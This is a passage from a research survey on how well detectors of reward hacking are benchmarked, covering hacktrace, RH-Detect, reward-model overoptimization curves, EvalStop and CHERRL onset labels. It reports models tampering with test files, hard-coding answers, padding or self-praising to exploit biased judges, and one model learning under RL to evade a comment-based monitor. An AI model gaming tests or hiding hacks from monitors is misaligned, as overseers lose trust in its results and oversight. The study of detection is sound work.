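Even with a single model, a detector may learn which problems the model hacks most often. Suppose a model hacks problem A in 90 of 100 attempts and problem B in 10 of 100. A detector that gives every attempt at A the same high score and every attempt at B the same low score ignores what the model did, but its pooled AUROC is 0.90. If we compare only attempts at the same problem, its AUROC falls to 0.5.

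For this reason, *hacktrace* calculates an AUROC for each problem and averages the results. Of its 315 test problems, 239 have both hacked and honest attempts and can contribute to the average. The main detector uses activations that the model computes anyway while writing code, and a combined version adds simple features of the finished files. The paper also reports much simpler detectors, including one that checks only whether the test file changed:

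| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations only | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The first row is a one-line baseline that checks whether the test file changed. It scores 0.920 in the editable setting, where 98.2% of the hacks change that file, and such a simple detector's success shows that the test is easy. It presumably falls short of a perfect score because honest attempts sometimes change the file too. The activation detector's 0.981 should therefore be compared with 0.920 rather than with chance. The 22 file features score higher than the activations in this setting, without using any information from inside the model.

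If we keep only the attempts that pass the visible tests, the activation detector's advantage over the one-line baseline becomes uncertain. The detector scores 0.906 and the baseline 0.884 on just 17 problems, a difference within the margin of error. In a repeat of the editable-test experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline scored 0.942, slightly above all three activation detectors tested, which scored between 0.894 and 0.939.

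Activations look more useful when the test file is read-only. But that setting has another easy cue, since 93% of the hacked solutions name the shortcut in a code comment. A detector based on word frequencies scored 0.967. The paper then used that detector as a penalty in reinforcement learning, and the model learned to evade it. By step 240, the detector's AUROC on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. It gave scores below 0.5 to 339 of 344 late hacks, most of which no longer had comments.

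This shows how heavily the word-based detector relied on what the model wrote about its code. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of those hacks, so it had evidently learned something beyond the comments.

#### Attempts and successful exploits

The dataset labels whether the model attempted each shortcut and whether the attempt worked. An attempt works if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. The distinction matters a great deal in the editable setting, where the test data contain 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes, 80% of which come from three problems.

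Detectors trained to recognise successes did well at that, with AUROCs from 0.882 to 0.987 for those that read activations. The same detectors scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts. A score below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank attempts as less suspicious than honest work. The low scores make sense because thousands of failed attempts in the training data had the same label as honest solutions. Training on attempts raised the scores to 0.962–0.998.

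Most of the successful examples in training came from the read-only setting, so the training data might have included too little test tampering. The paper checked this by training on the editable setting alone, with equal numbers of positive examples. Detectors trained on successes still scored only 0.44 and 0.18 on attempts. The problem was much smaller with read-only tests.

A benchmark that trains detectors only on successful hacks creates a serious problem for onset detection. A model may try many exploits that fail before it finds one that works, and the detectors may learn to treat those early failures as especially innocent, just when an alarm would be most useful.

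#### Removing permission to cheat

*hacktrace* ran its trained detectors unchanged on the neutral-prompt attempts, where the prompt doesn't give permission to cheat, and obtained AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00. If the detectors had learned to recognise that permission, they should have failed on these attempts. With read-only tests, the detectors caught 70–87% of shortcuts and flagged 0.1–0.4% of honest attempts, at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of honest attempts in the main data.

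This is a good reply to the narrow objection that the detectors had only learned the effects of the prompt, but the evidence is limited. The read-only test had just 37 shortcuts, from 10 problems. The editable test had 593, but its prompt still said that the model could rewrite the test file. The model, programming problems and possible exploits were also the same as before.

Changing the exploits reduced the detectors' performance more, though how well they transferred depended on which hacks were missing from their training examples. The main activation detector's AUROC on test tampering fell from 0.968 to 0.764 when test tampering was left out. Leaving out hard-coded answers instead made little difference, and the AUROC on hard-coding was 0.992.

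The paper also tested its detectors in a different programming environment. One version scored 0.917, but the version selected as best on the paper's own data scored only 0.634. Even the higher score may be too high, because the hacked solutions came from models that had learned to hack, while the honest ones came from the original model and from models trained with a penalty for hacking. A detector could raise its score by telling the models apart, as with Wilhelm and colleagues' adapters.

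### Comparing scores across datasets

RH-Detect combines eleven public datasets that use different methods of producing hacks, but Quan and colleagues had scored detectors on only six of them. Qwen 3.5 Flash achieved the pooled AUROC of 0.962 mentioned earlier, and its average across the six datasets is 0.943. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has a slightly lower pooled AUROC (0.960) but a higher average (0.951), so which detector ranks first depends on whether the results are pooled or averaged by dataset.

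A detector can score much higher on transcripts from sources it was trained on. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on these datasets to judge whether a transcript contained a hack. When training included all six sources, its AUROC on new transcripts from those sources was 0.997. When they left out one source at a time and tested on that source, the average was 0.895, compared with 0.859 before fine-tuning. On School of Reward Hacks, fine-tuning on the other five sources lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. They warn that a detector tested on a source it was trained on can exploit that source's repeated templates, its formatting and the way its creators assigned labels.

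In the part of RH-Detect taken from Countdown-Code, Quan and colleagues label a transcript a hack exactly when a particular check is missing from the rewritten test file. A text search for that check would therefore score perfectly. The four strongest detectors that covered all six sources were right on 98–100% of these transcripts, but this is weak evidence that they can find less obvious hacks.

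These are the same four detectors that were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on TRACE and MALT. MALT comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and contains human-reviewed transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some of the behavior in MALT arose unprompted, but the lower accuracy doesn't establish that detectors do well on induced hacks and fail on natural ones.

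The results don't fit the explanation that prompting makes hacks easy to detect. Every hack in TRACE was prompted, yet TRACE's hacks were harder to detect than those in four other sources. Three of those four also contain prompted hacks, but in the fourth, Countdown-Code, o4-mini cheated without being told to.

MALT also probably contributes few natural hacks to these scores. Of its 419 transcripts in the comparison, 407 are in a category of sabotage and matched clean runs, and Quan and colleagues classify the elicited sabotage as prompted. All the transcripts in that category come from MALT, so the results by category can also be used to estimate accuracy on each dataset separately. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick were right on 91–92% of the transcripts in that category. Given their combined scores, their accuracy on TRACE must have been only about 72–75%. Most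 of the gap therefore comes from TRACE, whose hacks were all written on request.

Induction may still make some hacks easier to detect, but this comparison can't measure that effect because the datasets also differ in other ways. To isolate it, researchers would need to run the same model on the same tasks with the same tools, with and without a push to cheat. The neutral-prompt attempts in *hacktrace* come close to this for one model and one kind of task, and the detectors still performed well on them.

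## Producing runs by overoptimizing a reward model

Researchers who plant an exploit decide in advance what the hack will look like. They can avoid this by training a model against a learned reward model until a higher score no longer means a better answer. Later work of this kind builds on the experiment in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

### The gold-standard experiment

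Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

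The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays the same but writes n answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To put both on one scale, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

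The gold reward, measured from a starting value of zero, fitted these two formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gains and b sets how fast the damage builds up. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of a run, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nonetheless found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward.

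Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), or a KL of a²/(4b²). It returns to its starting value of zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), or a KL of exp(2a/b − 2). It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

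### One run, three onsets

In a hypothetical run where the gold reward is d(1 − 0.1d) and the proxy reward is d(1 − 0.02d), the proxy exceeds the gold by 0.08d². Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this gap is 0.08 times the KL divergence.

| Event | KL | d | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reaches 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Gold reward peaks | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
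| Gold reward returns to its starting value | 100 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Each of these events is a defensible onset. The first marks when the proxy becomes misleading, the second when further training starts to do harm, and the third when the model is no better than it was before training. If d grows by 0.05 per step, they happen at steps 50, 100 and 200. An alarm at step 75 is then 25 steps late for the first event, 25 steps early for the second and 125 steps early for the third. A developer who stopped training at the first event would give up a quarter of the available improvement.

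The example is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and actual best-of-n sampling wouldn't reach a KL of 25. Sampling 60,000 answers per prompt gives a KL of only about 10, and a KL of 25 would take about 200 billion.

The peak is hard to locate because the gold reward stays within 1% of its maximum from step 90 to step 110, so a small measurement error could put the observed peak anywhere in that range. The usual rule of picking the highest measured point gives a step that looks precise but might differ by ten or more steps with another set of test prompts.

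In real runs, the position of the peak also depends on the training method. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) trained a small Qwen model with nine methods, using one reward model for training and a larger one as the gold standard. Averaged over five random seeds, the gold reward peaked at a KL of 27 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and at 39 under GRPO, a variant that compares answers to the same prompt. Across all nine methods, the peak ranged from 27 to 45. An alarm set at a KL of 30 would be slightly late for PPO and early for GRPO. The gap between proxy and gold reward at the peak also varied, from 1.10 to 2.03, so no single gap threshold would have identified every peak.

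KL can also fail to reveal hacking. Wang and colleagues point out in their reward-hacking survey that a model can adopt a rewarded habit, such as a flattering tone, while overall KL changes very little.

The amount of preference data used to train the proxy matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their idealised theory, the KL that the data can support grows at most with that logarithm, so ten times as much data adds no more than about 2.3 to the KL. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning. If the result carries over, researchers partly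 set the onset by choosing the size of the dataset, much as they do by choosing how many hacks to include in fine-tuning data.

### What the gold reward leaves out

The gold standard in these experiments is a model. No person judged the answers being optimized, although *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' gold labels as human preference. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are correlated. If both models scored a bad answer highly, the benchmark would count it as good and record no hacking.

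A gap between proxy and gold scores can also open without any exploit. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 1 then have an average gold score of 0.5, because high proxy scores are partly due to noise. The gap is now 0.5, but the gold score will keep rising as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to a different cause: optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. An onset based on the gap alone can't distinguish this cause from noise.

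A run can overoptimize a reward model without any individual answer being a hack. In best-of-n, the language model never changes, and only the choice among its answers goes wrong. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but if answers gradually become longer or more padded, none of them is obviously the first hack. These runs can therefore supply a reference onset for the whole run, but not reliable labels for its rollouts. They are a poor test for a transcript monitor, which might be right to find nothing suspicious in any one answer at the gold peak.

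Another drawback of the peak is that a live alarm cannot detect it at the time, because a plateau before further improvement looks the same as a plateau before decline.

### When the label and the detector are the same rule

One response is to wait until the decline is visible. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test a rule that stops a training job when its evaluation score has fallen twice in a row. They wanted to free up computing capacity on shared clusters.

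In the main experiment, about 80% of the 200 simulated jobs trained against a reward model, and the rest used other kinds of fine-tuning. The simulator made 60% of the reward-model jobs "hacking" and 40% "healthy". In a hacking job, the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then falls. In a healthy job, it rises until the end, apart from some noise. Each job ran an evaluation after every 15% of training.

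| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two consecutive falls (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every reward-model job at 50% or 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues hid the labels from the detector, but the test still isn't independent, because the simulator creates a hacking job by making its score fall and the detector checks for a falling score. With enough evaluations after the peak, only noise can make the detector wrong. Accordingly, precision and recall were both 100% when the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.01, but fell to 91.3% and 88.9% at 0.05. At 0.12 they were 81.1% and 69.6%, with a false-positive rate of 14%. These figures are useful for judging how well a two-fall rule works on noisy scores, but they aren't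 evidence that it can recognise reward hacking.

The weak result for the loss-based rule also follows from the design. The simulator uses the same range for hacking and healthy jobs when it picks the point at which the loss levels off, so the loss cannot distinguish them. The rule's 57.0% precision is what we'd expect from choosing reward-model jobs at random.

The fixed stopping rule, which stops every reward-model job, has a published false-positive rate of 64.5%. Its rate on healthy reward-model jobs must be 100%, so the published figure makes sense only if the denominator also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which the rule leaves alone. If all of EvalStop's false alarms were on healthy reward-model jobs, its rate among those jobs would be about 2.3% instead of 1.5%, which is still low. The correction matters more for the fixed rule, which Zhang and colleagues describe as destroying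 two thirds of the healthy jobs, when it actually stops every healthy reward-model job.

The simulator omits two cases that can occur in real training. An evaluation score can fall because training has become unstable, and a model can exploit its proxy without getting worse at the task. Zhang and colleagues call both of their curves idealisations and say the main test still missing is a replay of the detector on real training logs. They also expect more false alarms if the noise is correlated between evaluations or sometimes produces extreme values.

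The simulation is more informative about the fixed stopping rule, which stops every reward-model job halfway. The rule caught every hacking job, wasted the least compute on training past the peak, and had the shortest average completion time of any method, 39% shorter than EvalStop's. But it also stopped every healthy job while the job was still improving. Someone choosing a method from the first three results alone would pick this rule and miss the problem, which the test could detect only because it included healthy runs.

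Waiting for a second fall gives more certainty that a run has peaked, but it delays detection. With an evaluation every 15% of the run, the second fall comes at least 15% of the run after the true peak, or 30 steps in a 200-step run, unless noise triggers the rule early. Evaluating every 5% instead raised the share of planned compute that EvalStop saved from 9.9% to 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. Waiting for a third fall cut the number of jobs stopped from 93 to 57, presumably because many runs finished before a third fall could happen.

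### Detectors that read the gold reward

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) applied two gold-based measures to a real training run. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose steadily, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7% because the model mostly stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which may have cut off the final line.

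The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window. It should be close to 1 while the proxy is a good guide to the true reward and fall towards zero or below as the proxy becomes a worse one. In this run it stayed near zero throughout and finished at −0.02, because the proxy had never depended on whether an answer was correct. The metric correctly showed that the proxy was bad, but it never changed in a way that could mark an onset.

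Their other measure, the Regret Gap, does change over the run. With P and G as the smoothed proxy and true rewards, it equals

[P(t) − P(0)] − α[G(t) − G(0)].

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first 10% of training, assuming that the two rewards move together then. But in their 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The damage had apparently begun during the period used to estimate α. If the two rewards move in opposite directions in that period, α is negative, and any later loss of true reward shrinks the gap instead of widening it. Sahoo and Shenk also calculated both measures after the run had finished, and they had only one run.

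Whether a detector should be allowed to read the gold reward depends on what its designers claim it can do. *Evaluation Blindness* says that the reward and KL curves developers normally watch show no sign of the decline in gold reward, and that many production pipelines skip a separate quality evaluation or run it only on the final model. A detector that needs the gold reward can't help in those pipelines, and a high score for such a detector is not evidence that hacking can be detected without a trusted measure of quality.

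Developers who do run regular evaluations can reasonably use a rule like EvalStop's to decide when a noisy curve has turned. Researchers can test such a rule fairly if the reference onset contains information that the rule lacks. They could give the rule a small evaluation at each checkpoint, up to the current step only, and compute the reference from a much larger evaluation of the whole run. Human judgements of the same answers would be an even more independent reference. Researchers shouldn't define the onset as a gap of 0.5 and then credit a detector that computes the same gap from the same data. They should also compare detectors that receive the same evaluations, because detecting the onset from transcripts alone is harder.

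A detector that avoids the gold reward can still fail to be useful. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score that measures how lawyerly an answer looks and ignores whether it is correct. The score depends mainly on length, which the proxy also rewards, so training raised the average from 0.84 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Nearly all answers, right or wrong, then had about the same score. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. A benchmark also needs the diagnostic to be independent of the label.

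### A test on real runs without the gold reward

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, come closer to having both. They train a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of numbers, keeping what predicts human preference and discarding as much of the rest as possible. In this compressed space, they measure how far each later answer lies from the centre of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. They use Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how those earlier answers are spread.

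If the original answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new answer can be given a p-value. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, and a rise during training is supposed to show that hacking is getting worse. Under the same assumption, this share should be about 1% before reinforcement learning begins.

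Miao and colleagues checked this on reinforcement learning runs with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed common patterns of reward hacking. The hacked answers were consistently far from the original group, while normal answers stayed close to it. This is much better evidence than a simulated curve, because GPT-4's labels don't come from the distance measurement and the hacked and normal answers come from the same trained models.

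The evidence still concerns answers more than onsets. It doesn't settle what share of outliers should trigger an alarm, or how many steps before or after the gold peak the alarm would come. GPT-4 was also looking for familiar patterns, so it could have labeled an unfamiliar hack as normal. A model that learned a much better way of answering might also move away from its original answers, so the detector needs testing on clean runs with large, genuine improvements. The outlier pattern appeared with this kind of reward model but not with a standard one, which limits the method's practical use.

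A detector that never uses a gold score during a run can still depend on one through its settings. Wang, Liu and Blanchet kept their gold model out of the training updates, but they used it on a pilot set of prompts to decide how much error in the proxy their method should allow for, and again to tune other settings. They disclosed this, which makes it reasonable for a training method. Researchers who set an alarm threshold this way would need to use separate runs, and they couldn't claim that the detector works where no gold reward exists.

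## Labelling the onset by rule and by hand

Researchers who plant an exploit know what the hack will look like, and those who overoptimize a reward model have a curve to inspect, but both still have to pick the onset step. They can write a rule that computes it from the run's records or ask people to read the outputs and judge. The main example of a rule comes from CHERRL, the environment in which a small model learned to praise its own medical answers. Wang and colleagues describe the rule in enough detail for a reader to follow each choice and rescore the detectors tested in the paper.

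### How CHERRL computes a reference onset

The model in training is Qwen3-4B, and its reward has two parts. A larger language model serves as the clean judge and scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The same larger model also serves as the biased judge, which adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one chosen feature in the answer. The feature is certain words or phrases (a "lexical" bias), a polite closing ("tone"), self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues tried each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations.

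They then track two signals. The reward gap G(t) is the average difference at step t between the total reward and the clean score. The shortcut frequency M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring answers (total reward of at least 0.99) that match text patterns written for that run's shortcut. They average each signal over five steps centred on t, and they ignore M(t) wherever fewer than 20 answers score that high.

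To avoid relying on a single choice, they try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the frequency (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset, the earliest step at which both signals have reached their thresholds. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates are the ends of an interval around it.

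| Run | Reference onset | Interval | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

Wang and colleagues call these references operational and warn against treating them as absolute human ground truth, a warning that the details of the rule support.

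The reward gap, G(t), is the total reward minus the clean score. The total reward is the clean score plus a bonus, so the gap equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. The three gap thresholds therefore correspond to 16%, 20% or 24% of answers earning it. Answer quality cancels out in the subtraction, so the gap doesn't show whether there is harm. Both signals count the same behavior, one by having a language model read all the answers and the other by applying text patterns to the high-scoring ones.

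Using two counts guards against mistakes in either, but neither would detect a different exploit. The clean judge presumably has weaknesses too. Two authors checked it by hand at 24 evaluation steps and found an average error of 0.095 on the 0–1 scale, which is small but doesn't rule out an exploit that nobody planted. If the model found such an exploit before it found the injected bias, the reference onset would not change, and a detector that flagged the exploit would be penalised for being early.

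Shortcuts are also more common among high-scoring answers than among all answers, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose that 10% of answers use the shortcut and that, both with and without it, half of answers have a clean score of at least 0.49 and a tenth have at least 0.99. Out of 100 answers, 5 with the shortcut and 9 without it would then count as high-scoring. M(t) would be 36%, above all four of its thresholds, while the gap would be 0.05, below all three of its own.

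When one signal lags like this, picking the most frequent candidate amounts to picking the earliest. If both signals rise steadily and the gap always crosses last, the frequency thresholds make no difference, and the 12 threshold pairs give three candidates, each appearing four times. If the frequency always crosses last, they give four candidates, each appearing three times. The tie-break selects the earliest candidate in both cases. The reference onset is the first step of the interval in five of the six runs and one step later in VerInstruct lexical. It is therefore close to the onset under the loosest thresholds, although "most frequent" suggests a typical value.

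The format run shows how much this can matter. In a separate analysis with different smoothing, the shortcut's frequency passed 20% at step 171, 130 steps before the reference onset. The gap was therefore probably the slower signal. If so, the 142-step interval is how long the share of answers earning the bonus took to rise from 16% to 24%.

The size of the bonus can also shift the reference onset while the model's behavior hardly changes. Wang and colleagues repeated the format experiment with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In all three versions, the shortcut's frequency passed 20% at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311. But the reference onset was step 316 with the smallest bonus, step 301 with the usual one and step 262 with the largest. Fixed gap thresholds would have this effect, because the gap reaches 0.08 when 27% of answers earn a bonus of 0.3, but when only 8% earn a bonus of 1.0.

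### What the human audit tested

Five of the authors checked the labelling by hand. They took 120 answers from four of the runs, with ten from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it in each run. Each author marked the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. They could see the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the training step, the reward, the reference onset or one another's labels.

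All five gave the same label to 85 of the 120 answers, and their labels differed by only one level on 34 of the other 35. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.897.

This is good evidence that people can reliably see the shortcut in an answer once they know what it is, but it doesn't test whether step 301 is the right onset. The statistics measure the authors' agreement with one another, not with the rule, so they would be just as high if the rule had placed every onset a hundred steps too late. The sample is also too small to locate a threshold. With ten answers from around the onset, frequencies of 15% and 30% differ by about one and a half answers.

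Overall agreement can also be high even when agreement is low in the cases that matter most. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 items, some for whether a response was a hack and others for whether the text openly described the hack. They agreed on 111, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.85. But kappa was only 0.33 and 0.44 in the two hardest categories, where they read reasoning written by models trained by reinforcement learning. Each category had only 15 items, so these figures are rough. The language-model judges that the annotators were checking also performed worst in these categories.

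An onset by definition falls among the borderline answers, when the shortcut has appeared but is not yet obvious. CHERRL's alpha of 0.897 covers these answers together with those from well before and well after the onset. The earlier and later answers are probably easy to agree on, so agreement near the onset may be lower.

The human check in *hacktrace* was more direct, because it compared a person's labels with the dataset's own. An annotator who wasn't an author labelled 305 attempts without seeing the existing labels, using a language model to help read the code. The two sets of labels agreed 97.0% of the time on whether the attempt contained a shortcut (kappa 0.94), but only 78.5% of the time on the exact kind of shortcut. This supports the dataset's labels, which only need to describe single rollouts. An equivalent check for an onset benchmark would ask outsiders to choose the onset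 step themselves and compare their choices with the rule's.

### Scoring the detectors again

The detectors in CHERRL work from a cleaned copy of each run. It contains the step, prompt, answer, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score, the bonus or the text patterns. The authors built their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), which can sample answers from any step, compute statistics, run Python code and keep track of its hypotheses. They tested it with two models, Qwen3.5-plus (RHDA-Plus) and Qwen3.5-397B (RHDA-397B), and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus (CC-Qwen) and on three Claude models (CC-Sonnet, CC-Opus and CC-Haiku).

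The main score is the sum of each detector's distances from the reference onset over the six runs, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues also report the distance from the interval, which is zero for any answer inside it. The other two columns below show the main score recalculated from their published predictions. One uses the last step of each interval as the onset, and the other leaves out the format run.

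| Detector | Reference onset | Outside the interval | Last step of the interval | Reference onset, no format run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA-Plus | 120 | 11 | 124 | 38 |
| RHDA-397B | 167 | 20 | 95 | 83 |
| CC-Qwen | 198 | 80 | 184 | 158 |
| CC-Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 125 | 133 |
| CC-Opus | 274 | 224 | 396 | 94 |
| CC-Haiku | 420 | 329 | 460 | 390 |

Moving the onset to the end of each interval ranks RHDA-397B above RHDA-Plus and CC-Sonnet above CC-Qwen. It also cuts RHDA-Plus's lead over CC-Sonnet from 149 steps to one. A one-step lead is meaningless because repeated trials of either detector typically vary by about eight steps on a single run. The last step is no more correct than the reported onset, but it comes from the same 12 threshold pairs and is just as defensible under the rule. Using the middle of each interval leaves the published ranking unchanged.

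The format run, which has the least certain onset, has the most influence on the ranking. It supplies 82 of RHDA-Plus's 120 steps of error and 180 of CC-Opus's 274. Without it, CC-Opus moves from fifth place to third.

Measuring the distance from the interval avoids this, but it is very lenient on the format run, where five of the six detectors get a perfect score even though their answers range from step 331 to step 437. Runs that are harder to label have wider intervals, which makes it easier for a detector to be counted as right.

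RHDA-Plus does better than CC-Qwen under every version of the score, by 60 to 120 steps on the three point-based totals. Both use the same underlying model, so this supports the claim that RHDA's tools and search procedure help. The evidence for a finer ranking is weak.

A detector could not get these good scores by always giving the same answer. Always answering step 116 would give a total error of 964, and no other fixed answer does better. Even CC-Haiku's total error of 420 is less than half of that.

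Another simple rule might date the onset well, though, without reading any answers. It would look for the step at which the highest rewards became common. The detectors see the total reward, which includes the bonus, and since clean scores don't exceed 1, any raw reward above 1 must include the bonus. Wang and colleagues divide all the rewards in a run by the same number, so the highest ones still stand out. Their comparison doesn't include such a rule. They did find that showing rewards to a simple monitor didn't improve its dating, but that monitor read only three answers at each of 16 steps and couldn't run any calculations.

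The reference onsets are more reliable for coarser questions. Wang and colleagues studied why some biases take longer to exploit. For the first 60 steps of each run, they divided the odds that a successful answer contained the shortcut by the odds that an unsuccessful answer did. Hacking tended to start late in runs where this ratio was low. The rank correlation across the six runs is −0.83, and it doesn't change if the last step of each interval replaces the reference onset, because the runs keep their order.

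Even that result comes from a single run of each combination of bias and dataset. Deng and colleagues ran each of their eight test recipes ten times and found that the onset could vary considerably between repeats. When they used the median onset of five repeats to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%. Some of the differences between CHERRL's biases might therefore disappear with other random seeds, however carefully researchers label each run.

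### Right step, wrong mechanism

In the HealthBench self-praise run, RHDA-397B placed the onset at step 459, one step from the reference, and attributed it to the model exploiting a format template. The injected bias was self-praise, so a developer who acted on this report would have fixed the wrong part of the reward. The scoring ignores the explanation and records only the one-step error.

Other detectors also dated the onset correctly but misidentified the hack. CC-Qwen placed the onset in the VerInstruct self-praise run at step 490, inside the interval, but it too attributed the hack to formatting. CC-Haiku placed the VerInstruct lexical onset inside its interval but reported that the model was optimizing length, when it was repeating "empower" and related words. Wang and colleagues treat these explanations as diagnostic notes and don't score them.

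Some of the explanations may be partly right. A model that adds a paragraph of self-praise also makes its answer longer and changes its layout, so a detector could describe a side effect of the hack and still date the onset correctly. But a detector that flags any change in style would also find the right step in these runs, because the shortcut is a change in style. It would also raise false alarms in ordinary runs, where a model's style changes as it learns the task.

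The reverse can happen too. CC-Haiku put the onset in the HealthBench self-praise run at step 158, citing length inflation. This counts as 302 steps early, the largest error of any detector that gave an answer. It may be a mistake, but if the model was earning reward for padding by then, CC-Haiku found a hack that the reference cannot record.

Runs without hacking would help separate these explanations, and CHERRL includes some. The model never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Neither run is among the six scored, and the appendices show both only as training curves. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset with no injected bias. They don't report running a detector on any of these non-hacking runs, and the appendices contain no false-alarm test.

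Every scored run contains hacking, so the comparison rewards detectors for always raising an alarm. RHDA can finish without raising one if none of its hypotheses survives checking, but that never helps its score. The simple monitors that read a few answers at fixed steps gave no alarm in three of the six runs, which counts against them. On clean runs, they might have done better than RHDA or been just as unreliable. Including two to four clean runs could have revealed a high false-alarm rate, though that would be too few to establish a low one.

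### Several annotators instead of one rule

Statisticians have a similar problem with change-point detection, which means finding when a series of measurements abruptly starts to behave differently. Real series rarely come with the correct change points marked, so van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, had five people mark them in each of 37 series, such as oil prices and national output.

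The plots showed no dates, values or titles, so annotators couldn't recognise the 2008 financial crisis and mark it from memory. Annotators practised on artificial series with known changes and had to repeat the practice if they did badly. Five more artificial series were hidden among the real ones as a test. In three of them, everyone marked the change within three steps of the right answer, except for one person who missed it in one series. All five annotators left another series, which had no change, unmarked. The fifth had a seasonal pattern and was harder, and two annotators thought that it didn't change.

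Unlike CHERRL's audit, this hidden test compares the dates people give for a change with a known answer. Some annotators still found real series difficult, especially when a change took several steps and they had to decide whether the transition was a separate segment. Reward hacking also often spreads over several steps.

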